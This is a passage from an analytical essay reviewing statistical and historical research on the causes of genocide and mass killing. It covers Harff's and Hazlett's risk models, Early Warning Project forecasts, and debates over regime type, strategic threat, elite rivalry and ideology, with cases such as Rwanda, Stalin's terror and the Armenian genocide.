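### A worked example

Hazlett's corrected and restricted model is simple enough to work through by hand:

log-odds of genocide = 2.91 + 0.048 × upheaval + 1.32 (if exclusionary ideology) + 1.76 (if autocracy) − 1.53 × ln(trade)

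Trade must be expressed as a percentage of GDP (50 rather than 0.5) before taking the logarithm. Hazlett describes the variable as the natural logarithm of "the share of GDP due to exports and imports", which suggests using a fraction. But fractions would give a country with neither autocracy nor an exclusionary ideology a 99 per cent chance of genocide, when only about a quarter of crises led to one. Harff also gives the range of the same variable as 7 to 137, with a mean of 49, which fits percentages.

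Suppose a country in crisis has an upheaval score of 10 and trade worth 50 per cent of GDP. Both values are fairly ordinary, as the mean upheaval score is 8 and the highest is 46. The natural logarithm of 50 is 3.91, so without autocracy or an exclusionary ideology the log-odds are 2.91 + 0.48 − 5.99 = −2.60. Log-odds *x* correspond to a probability of 1/(1 + e^−x), which here is 7 per cent. Adding 1.32 to the log-odds for ideology raises the probability to 22 per cent, adding 1.76 for autocracy instead raises it to 30 per cent, and adding both raises it to 62 per cent. The other rows of the table repeat the calculation for countries that trade less or more.

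| Trade (% of GDP) | Neither | Ideology alone | Autocracy alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 23% | 53% | 64% | 87% |
| 50 | 7% | 22% | 30% | 62% |
| 100 | 3% | 9% | 13% | 36% |

The model assumes that ideology and unlimited power each multiply the odds by a fixed amount, whether or not the other is present (5.8 × 3.7 is about 22). The jump to 62 per cent is therefore not evidence that the combination has an extra effect of its own. Testing for one would require another term in the equation and probably many more than 33 genocides.

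Both categories are also much broader than "totalitarian" and "fanatical". Hazlett inferred from the data that Harff counted a government as autocratic if it scored 3 or more on Polity's ten-point autocracy scale, a threshold that includes many mixed regimes. Her exclusionary ideologies include rigid anti-communism and strict secular nationalism as well as Marxism–Leninism. The generals who ran South Korea until the 1980s are therefore classified the same way as the Khmer Rouge on both measures. The model gives some support to the idea that beliefs and unchecked power each contribute to mass killing, but it cannot be used to estimate how much worse the extreme cases are.

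These probabilities apply to a whole crisis, and some crises have lasted more than 40 years. Hazlett also built a yearly model from 1,041 country-years of crisis. In that model, autocracy did not predict genocide, but an exclusionary ideology still did, raising the chance of one starting the following year from 0.8 to 2.1 per cent.

The autocracy label adds little to the yearly model because the model also includes a separate measure of the constraints on the chief executive, and weak constraints are a large part of what makes a government autocratic. The chance of mass killing was 2.4 per cent where these constraints were weak and 0.6 per cent where they were strong. The label's small effect is therefore weaker evidence for ideology as the better explanation than it first appears.

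*Rulers as Mass Murderers* (Gates and Aydin 2006) splits democracy into three parts and reaches a similar result. Limits on executive power were associated with fewer mass killings, but wide political participation and open competition for the top job were not. If they are right, a country that holds regular elections but lets its president ignore the courts and the legislature gets little of the protection that people usually credit to democracy. This fits Rummel's view that checks on power matter most, while Hazlett's result for ideology fits the view that beliefs matter too.

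### Entering a crisis and killing in one

All the probabilities so far assume that a crisis has begun. A regime's overall risk of mass killing is the chance that it enters a crisis multiplied by the chance that it then commits mass killing, and regime type affects both.

Full democracies rarely collapse or fall into civil war, so they seldom reach the second stage. Harff notes that partial democracies, especially poor ones, enter such crises considerably more often than autocracies. Once in a crisis, though, an autocracy is more likely to commit genocide. In the example above, the chance without an exclusionary ideology was 30 per cent for the autocracy and 7 per cent for the other government. A partial democracy would have to enter crises more than four times as often as an autocracy for its overall risk to be as high.

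That comparison probably makes partial democracies look safer than they are, because Harff's model groups them with full ones. Hazlett separated the two in an alternative model that also controlled for steel production (a rough measure of state strength) and for whether the crisis began with a war. The odds of genocide were about six times as high in mixed regimes as in full democracies, and about thirteen times as high in firm autocracies. I would not rely on the exact multiples, which depend heavily on a few cases, but the order is plausible.

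Harff concluded that even partial democratic institutions reduce the likelihood of armed conflict and "all but eliminate" the risk that it leads to genocide. Both claims are hard to reconcile with the evidence. She herself reports that partial democracies fail more often than autocracies, and a 7 per cent risk is low but not close to zero.

Stable dictatorships pose a different problem because they are missing from the sample. Harff classed Saudi Arabia and North Korea, both autocracies, as having exclusionary ideologies, but neither is on her list of genocides and politicides since 1955. A government that nobody can challenge may have little need to start killing on a large scale. Or it may kill slowly, in prison camps that outsiders cannot inspect, so that researchers cannot date an onset. The argument about AI lock-in concerns regimes at least as secure as these, and we cannot simply apply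 to such regimes the odds ratios from civil wars and coups.

### Two centuries of democracy and mass killing

In *Development, Democracy, and Mass Killings*, Easterly, Gatti and Kurlat (2006) tested whether a country's income, population and Polity democracy score predicted mass killing in a given decade, whether or not the country was in crisis. Their data cover 163 episodes in 71 countries between 1820 and 1998.

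Higher democracy scores were associated with slightly fewer mass killings, but this association disappeared after controlling for income. The risk did not fall steadily as democracy scores rose. Among the second-richest quarter of observations, for example, mass killing occurred in 13 per cent of the least democratic group, 25 and 31 per cent of the next two groups, and 12 per cent of the most democratic group. Only countries that scored the maximum of 10 for a whole decade had a clearly lower risk, by about two-thirds.

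This seems to contradict Harff, who found a large difference between autocracies and other regimes. Both results can be true if partial democracies are less likely than autocracies to commit mass killing during a crisis, but have so many more crises that their overall rates are similar. This is an inference from two separate studies, and other differences between them could explain the conflicting results.

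In the nineteenth century, mass killing was more common in more democratic countries (a correlation of 0.42), because these were often the ones conquering colonies or destroying indigenous peoples. In the twentieth century the correlation was −0.16, and the most democratic quarter of countries was significantly less likely to commit mass killings. Easterly and colleagues point out that most victims of democratic governments had no vote, so democracy seems to have protected voters much better than people who were ruled without a vote.

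The record on severity looks far more favourable to democracy. The most democratic quarter of the observations accounts for only 0.1 per cent of deaths, and the less democratic half for about 70 million deaths. The regression results are weaker. Deaths fell as democracy increased, but the result was significant only at the 10 per cent level, and only when the model allowed income to have different effects in the two centuries. The average toll was also highest in the second-least democratic quarter, whereas Rummel's theory predicts that it would be highest in the least democratic.

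Five episodes in China, the Soviet Union and Germany account for 71 per cent of the deaths, although Easterly and colleagues reduced their influence by using the logarithm of the death toll. Cambodia and Rwanda are missing because their data on income or democracy were incomplete. Rich countries also tend to be democratic, which makes the effects of income and democracy hard to separate. But open societies are more likely to record their own massacres, so the data may understate how much democracy helps.

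*Development and the Risk of Mass Atrocities* (Hoeffler, 2016) surveyed the statistical literature and compared nine of the main studies. War was among the most reliable predictors. About 93 per cent of mass atrocities between 1900 and 2013 took place during a war within a state. The results for democracy were mixed. Several studies found that it lowers the risk, though one of these found only a small effect, and others found no robust association.

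Some of the disagreement comes from the choice of dataset. Hoeffler describes a study in which Frank Wayman and Atsushi Tago ran the same kind of model on Rummel's cases and on Harff's. Regime type and communist rule predicted mass killing in Rummel's data but not in Harff's. Wayman and Tago argue that the results differ because Rummel also counted indiscriminate killing, which autocracies, especially communist ones, are more prone to than the destruction of a particular group. If so, Harff's narrower definition excludes some of the killing by totalitarian regimes.

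Hoeffler also reports a result that weakens the case that regime type matters once a crisis has begun. José Montalvo and Marta Reynal-Querol found that democracy was a more reliable predictor than income across all countries, but that income was more reliable when they looked only at civil wars. Harff found the opposite about poverty. Her sample includes coups and other regime collapses as well as wars, which may explain the difference, but the disagreement still makes the effect of autocracy once a crisis has begun less certain than Hazlett's coefficient suggests. Hoeffler speaks only of "correlates", because few of the studies address the possibility that atrocities also cause poverty or political change.

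### Forecasting since Harff

Forecasting is a harder test of a model than fitting it to the past. Harff applied her model to 25 countries with armed conflicts in 2001. Burma had five of the six risk factors, and she named the Muslims of Arakan, now usually called the Rohingya, among the possible victims there. She thought the danger was easing, because the ruling generals were negotiating with opponents and opening the country to foreign investment. In 2017 the army drove out most of the Rohingya in a campaign that the Early Warning Project calls a genocide. By then Burma had an elected civilian government that did not control the army.

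Hazlett tested his models on 18 crises that had begun since Harff's data ended. None had led to genocide, and the corrected version of Harff's model gave an expected number of 1.4, which was close. But a test that includes no genocides cannot show whether a model would predict one. The test excluded the mass killing in Darfur in 2003 because the database treated it as part of a Sudanese crisis that had begun in 1983.

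The main public forecast today is the Early Warning Project's annual ranking, which has appeared since 2014. It covers every country with more than 500,000 people, whether or not there is a crisis. The method is still logistic regression, according to *Countries at Risk for Intrastate Mass Killing 2024–25* (2024), but it adds a penalty on large coefficients that shrinks the less useful ones towards zero. An algorithm chooses among more than 30 factors using data on mass killings since 1960, whereas Harff chose her six by hand.

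The candidate predictors in the Early Warning Project's *Countries at Risk for a New Intrastate Mass Killing* (2025) include population, infant mortality, coup attempts, battle deaths and earlier mass killings. They also include separate measures of censorship, bans on political parties, repression of civil society and the exclusion of social groups from power, but no overall label for regime type and no measure of rulers' ideology. The project says it had to leave out some potentially useful predictors, such as dangerous speech, for lack of suitable data, so the absence of ideology is no evidence that it doesn't matter.

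The project tested the model by building it on earlier years and checking it against later ones. In a typical year, about two-thirds of the countries that had a new mass killing were among the 30 it ranked highest. New mass killings are rare, starting in about two of 168 countries a year, so roughly one in twenty of the top 30 has one in a given year, compared with fewer than one in 150 of the rest. Most warnings are therefore false alarms, but the list narrows the search considerably. Members of the project said in *A new project wants to forecast mass killings before they happen* (The Monkey Cage, 2015) that Egypt, Nigeria and South Sudan had all ranked among the highest risks before state-led killing began there. They added that it was too early to judge their record with much confidence.

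Burma, Chad and Sudan top the ranking for 2025–26. India is fourth. The Wire's *India among top countries at risk of mass atrocities* puts India's chance of a new mass killing by the end of 2026 at 7.5 per cent, the highest for any country without one already in progress. China is 27th, and North Korea is not in the top 30.

The most repressive governments do not come first in this ranking, partly because the forecast covers killing by rebels and militias as well as by governments, and because populous countries have had more mass killings in the past. The forecast also covers only new episodes, so a regime does not score higher for continuing what it already does. The project acknowledges that its data on closed countries such as North Korea may be misleading. Even so, the ranking is consistent with Harff's finding that mass killing usually starts where a government is fighting for control,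 and that a firmly established dictatorship is not the most likely place for it to start.

It is unclear whether the danger is growing or shrinking. Hazlett estimated that, with other conditions at their average, the yearly chance of genocide in a country in crisis fell from about 3 per cent in the mid-1970s to less than 0.5 per cent in the 2000s. None of the factors in his model explained the fall. But more recently, Akinwotu (2026) reports in *Conflicts around the globe hit highest levels since World War II*, the Uppsala Conflict Data Program found that massacres in the Sudanese city of El Fasher had pushed deliberate violence against civilians in Africa to its highest level since the Rwandan genocide. Mass killing was already under way in Sudan, so El Fasher need not count as a new onset. Onsets could have stayed rare while the number of deaths rose.

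## War, threat and rivalry among rulers

Most mass killings begin while a government is fighting to keep control, but that correlation doesn't explain why killing civilians would help it. In *Final Solutions*, Valentino argues that leaders choose mass killing to gain or keep power when they believe something threatens it. On this strategic account, hatred between groups explains much less than people usually suppose, and we should look first at the ruler's situation. Regime type matters only so far as it changes that situation or what the ruler would lose by killing.

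### Killing the people who feed the guerrillas

Guerrillas avoid open battle and rely on local villagers for food, shelter and information. Mao compared them to fish swimming in the sea of the people. An army that cannot catch the guerrillas may try to "drain the sea" by killing the villagers or driving them out.

Valentino, Huth and Balch-Lindsay (*Draining the Sea*, 2004) looked for this pattern in 147 wars between 1945 and 2000. Mass killing was significantly more likely in guerrilla wars than in other wars. Among guerrilla wars, it was much more likely when the guerrillas had strong, active local support or posed a major military threat to the regime. The second comparison is better evidence for the strategic account, because a government that simply hated the villagers would not need to wait until the guerrillas became dangerous.

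According to Hoeffler, democracy reduced the chance of mass killing in these wars by a statistically significant but small amount. Wars between ethnic or religious groups were no more likely than others to involve mass killing.

Villagers may also support guerrillas partly because the army has already been killing them, so the support could be a result of the violence as well as a cause. Researchers still disagree about the basic finding. *Does Warfare Matter* (Balcells and Kalyvas, 2014) found that irregular civil wars bring more violence against civilians than conventional ones, while *Varieties of civil war and mass killing* (Krcmaric, 2018) gives reasons to doubt that guerrilla wars are worse for civilians.

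Regime type looks more important in *Military Capacity and State-perpetrated Killings during Internal Conflicts* (Chae 2025), which examines what governments do with a strong army. Weak armies may abuse civilians because hungry soldiers steal and commanders cannot control them. A strong army has fewer such reasons but is much more capable of abuse. Across 60 governments and 195 rebel groups from 1990 to 2011, military strength made deliberate killing of civilians more likely under autocracies and less likely under democracies. Chae's explanation is that such killing does more political damage to elected leaders, who answer to voters and other institutions.

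This restraint did not extend to ethnic groups shut out of power. Stronger armies were more likely to attack them under either kind of government. One of Chae's examples is Sri Lanka, which had an elected government and in 2009 spent about 75 times as much per soldier as Somalia did. On the night of 9 May that year, Sri Lankan shelling killed or wounded 430 Tamil civilians near a no-fire zone. The study counts any case with at least 25 deaths in a year, so most of its cases are far smaller than a mass killing, and the pattern may not hold for mass killings.

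### Political openings or concentrated power

In *State-Sponsored Mass Murder*, Krain (1997) tested the strategic account against the idea that concentrated power leads to mass killing. His "openings" are events that disrupt the existing political order, such as civil wars, international wars, decolonisation and unconstitutional changes of government. From 1949 to 1982, civil war was the most consistent predictor of the onset of genocide or politicide. The other openings had some effect, especially when two or more occurred together. Openings were also a better predictor than the concentration of power of how many people a government would kill.

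Rummel had concluded nearly the opposite, but he and Krain were partly answering different questions. Rummel totaled each regime's killing over its whole life, so his Soviet figure combines the civil war with the terror of the 1930s. Such totals can show which regimes killed most but not when they did it. Krain studied when killing starts, and a feature that hardly changes from year to year cannot explain why killing starts in one year and not another. We would therefore expect roughly Krain's result on onset even if Rummel were right.

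They do disagree about severity. Krain's dates matter a great deal here, because a study that begins in 1949 leaves out Hitler and nearly all of Stalin's killing, the cases that give Rummel's theory most of its support. But Rummel's own analysis gives Krain some support too. When he included deaths in war and rebellion, governments' killing of their own people split into two uncorrelated patterns, one associated with total power and the other with rebellion. There seem to be at least two kinds of mass killing, and Krain's sample seems to contain mostly the second.

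In *Triggers for Mass Killing*, Valentino (2016) examined the timing more closely. He took all 32 domestic mass killings by states that began between 1990 and 2013 and caused at least 1,000 deaths, and recorded what had happened one, two and five years before each one. He also coded ten randomly chosen years from other high-risk countries. The table gives the share of cases with at least one event of each kind.

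| Event | Year before | Second year before | Fifth year before | Other high-risk years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New national leader | 44% | 16% | 9% | 20% |
| First major attack or coup attempt | 50% | 25% | 6% | 10% |
| New opposition movement, or a major success for one | 53% | 41% | 19% | 10% |
| Protests, strikes or riots | 53% | 34% | 28% | 40% |

(Valentino's text gives 47 per cent for first attacks and coups, which is one case fewer.) New leaders and first attacks are the most informative. Large protests are nearly as common in high-risk countries that don't go on to mass killing as in those that do.

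Valentino also identified the main trigger in each case, and in 26 of the 32 it was one of these four kinds of event. In three others he found no trigger that met his criteria, but the killing still followed rebel attacks or a small protest. None of the 32 cases followed a period of calm. This strongly supports the strategic account, but Valentino defined triggers mainly as things that the rulers' opponents did or that the rulers could not control. He was therefore likely to find a provocation if there was one, and unlikely to notice if a ruler had been planning to kill anyway.

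### Rivals inside the regime

Some mass killings happen in places without guerrillas, so guerrilla war cannot explain them. *Genocidal Consolidation* (Van der Maat 2020) lists 31 occasions since 1945 on which a leader began killing at least 10,000 civilians a year. Nineteen were campaigns against guerrillas. In the other twelve, including Cambodia in 1975 and Rwanda in 1994, the victims lived mostly in areas the government already controlled. Van der Maat thinks the leader in these cases was trying to defeat a rival faction within the regime. Scholars have tended to attribute such cases to ideology instead, because killing these civilians took manpower and was likely to provoke resistance.

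Van der Maat argues that a leader may kill a third party instead of attacking a rival because a direct attack would give the rival's supporters a reason to unite and fight back, while violence against an outgroup divides them. The leader's faction raises militias from people who stand to gain from the killing, and every local official then has to join in, stand aside or resist. Officials who had backed the rival can save themselves by going along with the killing, and many do. Those who resist reveal their loyalties, and the militias can deal with them one at a time. Eventually the rival has no local base left, and the leader can purge him safely.

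Rwanda is the clearest case. By 1994 hardliners around President Habyarimana were competing with Hutu reformers for control of the state. After unknown attackers shot down the president's plane in April, the hardliners began the genocide of the Tutsi. Resistance was strongest where the reformers had been dominant, and security officials there organised the population against the killers. As the hardliners took over neighbouring communes, militias from those areas became free to raid the communes that still resisted. Most officials then stepped down or complied, and the militias killed or drove out most of those who still refused. Within two weeks the hardliners had broken Hutu opposition across the government's territory, and they forced the army's top leaders into hiding.

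Other facts about Rwanda fit van der Maat's theory less well. On the first morning, soldiers murdered the prime minister, Agathe Uwilingiyimana, a Hutu who opposed the hardliners, along with several other moderate politicians. So the hardliners attacked their rivals directly, before most of the genocide had taken place. The theory explains how they subdued the provinces better than how they took the capital. The hardliners were also fighting a war against a Tutsi-led rebel army, which gave them a more ordinary strategic motive.

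To test the theory more widely, van der Maat collected data on authoritarian regimes from 1950 to 2004. If he is right, mass killing away from guerrilla areas should begin when rivalry is high, purges of the elite should accompany it, and leaders who use it should be less likely to be ousted by insiders than similar leaders who don't. The first two patterns should not appear in campaigns against guerrillas, so those campaigns are a useful comparison. He recorded purges of potential challengers in 152 of 1,042 country-years. He concluded that this kind of mass killing is closely connected to how authoritarian leaders consolidate power.

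The evidence is weaker than it appears, because only ten leaders were responsible for the twelve killings (Mao for three of them). Van der Maat also measures rivalry by rumours of coups, including mere allegations. Rulers often allege a plot to justify a purge, so a year can count as one of high rivalry because the ruler was preparing a purge, whether or not he had a rival.

The prediction about survival is hard to test with ten leaders. Only one of them, Micombero of Burundi, fell to a coup within five years, whereas insiders removed about a quarter of the 396 leaders in van der Maat's comparison. That difference could easily be due to chance. Rebels or foreign armies removed two of the ten, in Rwanda and Cambodia, compared with 2 per cent of the 396. This is at least consistent with his suggestion that a leader who kills on this scale becomes safer from insiders but more vulnerable to everyone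 else.

Rivalry is also far more common than mass killing. Van der Maat's data include 318 country-years with coup rumours, so even if rivalry caused all twelve mass killings, more than 95 per cent of those years passed without one starting. His later book, *Elite Rivalry, Mass Killing and Genocide in Authoritarian Regimes* (2024), has a chapter on Ivory Coast as a case of rivalry and ideology without mass killing. (Valentino does count Ivory Coast in 2010, because his threshold is lower.) The book's claim that mass killing is a rational response to rivalry and "not ideological" goes further than the evidence. Rivalry may explain why a leader acts when he does, but most leaders with rivals arrest, exile or shoot them without also killing tens of thousands of other people.

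Regime type still matters in this theory, which applies only where losing a struggle for power can mean prison or death and no court or legislature can stop the winner. Van der Maat found no democracy that had killed on this scale outside a guerrilla war. The theory may also apply to partly elected governments. *The Puzzle of Genocidal Democratization* (van der Maat and Holmes, 2023) links atrocities in Burma to rivalry within its military while the country was democratising.

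### Contested power and secure power

Most of this evidence concerns rulers who faced challengers or had only just taken power. Killing is useful to such rulers in ways it would not be to a ruler whom nobody can challenge. Van der Maat points out that if ideology alone drove mass killing, rational leaders should do it when they are most secure, because the risk is lowest then.

By that test, the record mostly favours the strategic account. New leaders were in power for about a quarter of the country-years in van der Maat's data but began five of the twelve mass killings away from guerrilla areas. A sixth killing, in Indonesia, accompanied the army's bid for power. The numbers are too small to prove much, but Valentino's figures for new leaders point the same way. Valentino also saw no evidence that a sharp rise in a government's own military strength sets off mass killing. The closest of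 his 32 cases is Sri Lanka in 2009, where the rebels' collapse gave the army access to the civilians behind rebel lines.

This suggests that seizing power is dangerous almost regardless of who does it. A small group that takes over a state usually has rivals to remove and faces a population that has not yet accepted its rule. If these were the only reasons for the danger, it should fall once the group had won.

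Stalin's case is the main reason to doubt it. By 1937 he had defeated every organised opposition within the Communist Party, and no rebel army threatened him. That July his government began setting quotas of people to arrest and shoot in each region, and by November 1938 the secret police had shot about 680,000. Many of the victims were former kulaks (peasants whom the state had classed as rich), priests, or members of minorities such as the Poles, and had no means of challenging him. Stalin also had 98 of the 139 members and candidate members of the party's Central Committee shot. Mass killing and elite purges happened together, as van der Maat's theory predicts, but no rival faction was strong enough to make such an indirect method necessary.

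The usual strategic explanation for Stalin's terror is that he expected a war and wanted to destroy anyone who might side with the enemy. Molotov, who had been his head of government, still defended the terror on those grounds decades later. Fear of war may well have been part of the motive. But people who might turn traitor if war came are a much weaker threat than a rebel army that already exists, and a ruler who will kill over a threat that weak can always find another.

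Mao's Cultural Revolution, which began in 1966, is a less clear counterexample. After the Great Leap famine, Liu Shaoqi and other leaders had taken over much of the daily work of government, and Mao wanted to remove them. Van der Maat therefore has some reason to count it as a case of rivalry. But Mao had the army's support, and Liu fell without a fight. At least several hundred thousand people died, and much of the killing took place in 1968 and later, after Liu had lost all power, when soldiers and new local authorities were restoring order. Rivalry may explain why Mao started the Cultural Revolution, but not most of the deaths.

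Secure rulers are a small minority of those who begin mass killings, but they may be responsible for most of the victims. As Hoeffler notes, the Soviet Union, China and Nazi Germany committed most of the killing in Rummel's count. For most of the time these killings went on, Stalin, Mao and Hitler had no rival at home who could realistically have removed them. Hitler was fighting a world war, so he was secure only in the sense that no German was likely to overthrow him. Contested power therefore seems to lead to mass killing more often, but it may well not lead to more deaths.

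To settle the matter, we would need to know how often mass killing begins per year of secure rule and per year of contested rule. We would have to classify rulers as secure or contested before any killing starts, using signs of threat that they cannot invent, such as actual coup attempts, rebel-held territory, or other politicians with their own troops. We could not rely on purges or alleged plots. We would also want to know how many people each kind of ruler kills.

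Another approach is to follow the same ruler over time. If threats drive the killing, it should fall once the threats have gone. It did under Franco, whose forces killed tens of thousands of people during the Spanish Civil War and the years just after it, but far fewer in the three decades of secure rule that followed. Under Stalin, the killing rose instead. The Soviet secret police executed at most a few thousand people a year in the late 1920s, while he was still competing with Trotsky and Bukharin, but over 300,000 a year in 1937 and 1938, after he had defeated both.

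Valentino puts his theory in terms of the threats a ruler perceives, so a defender of the strategic account can reply that Stalin perceived enemies everywhere. But this makes the theory much harder to refute, since we can attribute an imaginary enemy to any secure ruler who kills. A defender who replies this way also concedes part of the argument, because if Stalin saw a Polish railway worker or a village priest as a danger to the Soviet state, his actual position in 1937 does not explain why.

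## Whether ideology causes mass killing

If village priests were no real danger to Stalin in 1937, ideology is the obvious candidate to explain why they looked dangerous to him. Some scholars regard fanatical belief as the source of the worst killing. Others think rulers kill for strategic reasons and that their beliefs matter much less. Leader Maynard rejects the choice between these views because he thinks ideology shapes what a ruler sees as a threat and what he expects killing to achieve.

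### Fanatical belief as the source

*Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* lists three traits of fanaticism. The first is absolute certainty, which usually rests on an authority that the fanatic thinks cannot be wrong, such as a holy book, a leader or a party. The Khmer Rouge, for example, taught that their organisation could not make mistakes. The second is the division of people into good and evil, with a sacred "us" against an irredeemable "them". The third is a readiness to use any means, including mass violence.

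The most dangerous fanatics have all three traits to a high degree. A Nazi who thought his racial theories were only probable might drop them when the evidence went against him. Someone without hatred has no motive for mass harm, and someone who hates but refuses to use violence won't commit it. Strong moral conviction alone does not make someone a fanatic. Althaus and colleagues give the example of Martin Luther King, whose views were radical for his time but who stayed open to evidence, built coalitions and opposed violence.

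Their main historical evidence is that these leaders held their beliefs before they took power. Hitler published the first volume of *Mein Kampf*, which already displayed all three traits, in 1925, eight years before he became chancellor. Lenin called for "a desperate, bloody war of extermination" in 1906, and wrote in 1913 that Marxist doctrine was "omnipotent because it is true". Mao, too, was certain of his doctrine and ready to use violence long before he took power in 1949. If the beliefs had come later, we might suspect that power had made these men fanatical, or that they had adopted the beliefs to excuse what they already meant to do.

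The evidence is better for Hitler than for Lenin. In 1906, after a failed uprising in Moscow, Lenin was urging workers to fight the tsar's troops, which is not the same as planning to kill civilians. We also know these three men's early writings mainly because of what they did later. To judge how dangerous such beliefs are, we would have to count the people who held them and took power without killing on that scale. Fidel Castro won power in a guerrilla war and built a one-party Marxist–Leninist state, yet Cuba is not on Harff's list of genocides and politicides.

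Althaus and colleagues put fanaticism among the handful of most important causes of eight of the ten deadliest atrocities, alongside political instability, power struggles and leaders' personalities. They also see some fanaticism in the other two, in the colonial racism of the Congo and the fervent nationalism of the First World War. Counting these beliefs as fanaticism weakens their case. Almost any government that kills on a large scale holds some belief that degrades its victims, and if a trace of such belief is enough, no atrocity could count against the theory.

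### Ideology as secondary to strategy

In the doctoral thesis behind *Final Solutions*, Valentino argues that mass killing usually begins with a small group of political or military leaders, who often carry it out without active support from the rest of society. He sees mass killing as a strategy and argues that popular hatred explains little of it, because every country has divisions between "us" and "them" but very few have mass killings.

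Valentino's scepticism about ideology has limits. Leader Maynard quotes his description of mass killing as serving leaders' "most important ideological or political objectives", and counts him among the scholars who combine strategy with ideology. In Valentino's communist cases, for example, the rulers wanted to take land from the peasants who farmed it. Killing may have been a calculated way to overcome resistance, but only a government with a particular ideology would have had that aim.

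Other scholars go further and treat ideology as little more than an excuse. They point out that few of the people who do the killing are committed believers. Most are ordinary people who follow orders, go along with their comrades, or want loot or promotion. This is good evidence about the killers' motives but much weaker evidence about those of their commanders. If a ruler orders a massacre because of what he believes, and his soldiers obey because everyone else is obeying, his belief is still one of the causes.

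The sceptics' other argument is harder to answer. War, economic collapse and dictatorship all make extreme ideas more popular, so an extreme ideology may be a symptom of the same crisis that leads to the killing. Answering this requires evidence from before the crisis, or a comparison of governments that held different beliefs but faced similar crises.

### Extreme versions of ordinary security thinking

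*Rethinking the Role of Ideology in Mass Atrocities* (Leader Maynard, 2014) identified six recurring ways of justifying atrocities. Leader Maynard's later book develops a full theory of how these justifications lead to mass killing. The theory starts from the fact that every state has an army, police and intelligence services whose job is to find and deal with threats. Some people in and around government, whom he calls hardliners, favour much harsher methods than others.

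A crisis such as a war or a rebellion then makes killing civilians possible and perhaps tempting, but rarely the obvious choice. Most people find it abhorrent, and it often backfires. When Guatemala's army massacred Maya villagers to defeat left-wing guerrillas, many Maya joined the guerrillas. Leader Maynard argues that the crisis alone cannot explain why a government chooses mass killing, because there is nearly always a reasonable strategic case against it.

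Whether a government chooses mass killing depends on whether hardliners dominate it and can win enough people over to six ideas: that the targeted civilians are a threat, that they are guilty of serious crimes, that they do not belong to the same community, that killing them is brave and dutiful, that it will bring great benefits later, and that nothing else will work. Each is an extreme version of something ordinary governments say about criminals and foreign enemies, and none requires the goal of a perfect society. Once killing begins, it tends to spread these ideas further.

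Even the Nazis used security arguments to justify mass killing. In October 1943 Himmler told a meeting of party leaders that he had decided to kill Jewish children as well as adults because the children would otherwise grow up to take revenge. The Nazis had created that danger themselves by murdering the parents, and only someone who already saw all Jews as enemies would have responded by killing the children.

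Not everyone who carries out a mass killing has to believe in it. Some are true believers, especially among leaders, but many more accept some of the justifications without much thought. Conformists obey because their colleagues and superiors expect it. Opportunists want property or promotion. Leader Maynard argues that ideology directs even the conformists and opportunists, because it determines what their superiors expect and reward. For example, ambition may explain why an official obeys his minister's order to deport Armenians, but it doesn't explain why the minister wants them deported.

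That example comes from the Ottoman Empire's genocide of Armenians in 1915–17, which Leader Maynard uses to illustrate the theory. The Ottomans were at war with Russia and feared that Armenian nationalists would help the Russians. The fear had some basis. Early in 1914, under Russian pressure, the government had agreed to let European inspectors oversee its Armenian provinces. After Russia defeated an Ottoman army at Sarikamish in the winter of 1914–15, some Armenian guerrillas and villages fought the Ottomans. But most Armenians did not rebel, many were serving in the Ottoman army, and the government had milder ways to guard against a revolt. Its leaders instead treated the whole Armenian population as an enemy, and between 500,000 and 1.5 million people died.

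Much of the ideological conviction behind the deportations came from the ruling party's leaders. Many local people seized the deportees' houses, land and shops, whether or not they shared the party's nationalism. Officials who disagreed came under pressure to comply. Mehmed Celal, the governor of Aleppo, resisted orders to deport Armenians, so the government moved him to Konya and later dismissed him.

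Other empires had similar fears without committing genocide. Palcu-Johnston (2023), in *The Strategic Versus the Neo-Ideological Model*, a master's thesis at McGill University, summarises a study by the political scientist Zeynep Bulutgil comparing the Armenians with the Italians of Austria-Hungary and the Muslims of Russia's South Caucasus. All three empires were fighting on several fronts, and some members of each minority collaborated with the enemy, but only the Ottomans responded with genocide. Bulutgil argues that the Ottoman leaders had risen by mobilising people along ethnic lines, so they readily believed the worst of the Armenians and had much to lose by making concessions to them.

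The strategic account can also explain the part about concessions, since it concerns political interest. The comparison also depends on which minorities are chosen. In 1916 Russia put down a revolt in Central Asia so brutally that at least tens of thousands of Kazakhs and Kyrgyz died. Still, the comparison gives Leader Maynard some support on the main point in dispute. As Palcu-Johnston describes it, Valentino's account of the Armenian case also includes the leaders' mistaken belief in a coordinated uprising. Valentino and Leader Maynard agree on most of the facts but differ over whether that mistake needs an ideological explanation or whether any frightened government might have made it.

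The theory could easily become true by definition, because any government that orders the killing of civilians must have persuaded itself, or be ready to tell others, that the killing is justified. Leader Maynard replies that his argument would be circular only if he inferred the beliefs from the killing itself. He looks for justifications that came earlier, which is the right standard. But the four cases he studies in depth are all mass killings, so we can't use them to estimate how often a government dominated by hardliners gets through a crisis without mass killing. He discusses some peaceful outcomes elsewhere in the book, and claims only that his account is the most plausible one.

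### How Harff coded exclusionary ideology

Statistical studies need a measure of ideology for every country and year, and several use Harff's. Her list of exclusionary ideologies includes strict Marxism–Leninism, rule by Islamic law (Shari'a), rigid anti-communism, doctrines of ethnic superiority and strict secular nationalism. It also includes the "Pancasila Democracy" of Suharto, the general who ruled Indonesia from the late 1960s until 1998. Harff assigned the labels herself, using standard political handbooks. A second team then coded the countries independently, and the researchers used further sources to settle disagreements.

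Harff's finding that exclusionary governments commit genocide does not look entirely circular, as it would be if she had called governments exclusionary because they committed genocide. Her model uses each government's ideology in the year before the killing. Of the 18 countries she names as examples of exclusionary ideology, 11 have no genocide or politicide on her list, among them East Germany, Taiwan, South Africa and Turkey. In the updated version of her labels that Palcu-Johnston uses, governments have an exclusionary ideology in 21 per cent of country-years, but a mass killing begins in fewer than 1 per cent.

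The labels also depend partly on how governments behave. Communist parties ruled both Poland and East Germany, but Harff counts only East Germany as exclusionary, because Poland tolerated some independent organisations or private business. Harff also leaves out Bahrain and Oman because they permit some expression of other religions. The label therefore partly measures repression, and its link with genocide may mean only that governments which already persecute people are more likely to kill them.

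Pancasila is the hardest entry to defend. Sukarno, Indonesia's first president, set out its five principles in 1945: belief in one God, humanity, national unity, democracy and social justice. None of them refers to an enemy, although a government could turn the first against communists. Sukarno and Suharto both professed them, so the doctrine became exclusionary under Suharto because of how he used it. Suharto was not yet in power in 1964, the year before Indonesia's largest mass killing began, so his version cannot count as an ideology already in force then. Harff herself classes the killing of 1965–66 as retribution after a coup attempt rather than as an ideological genocide.

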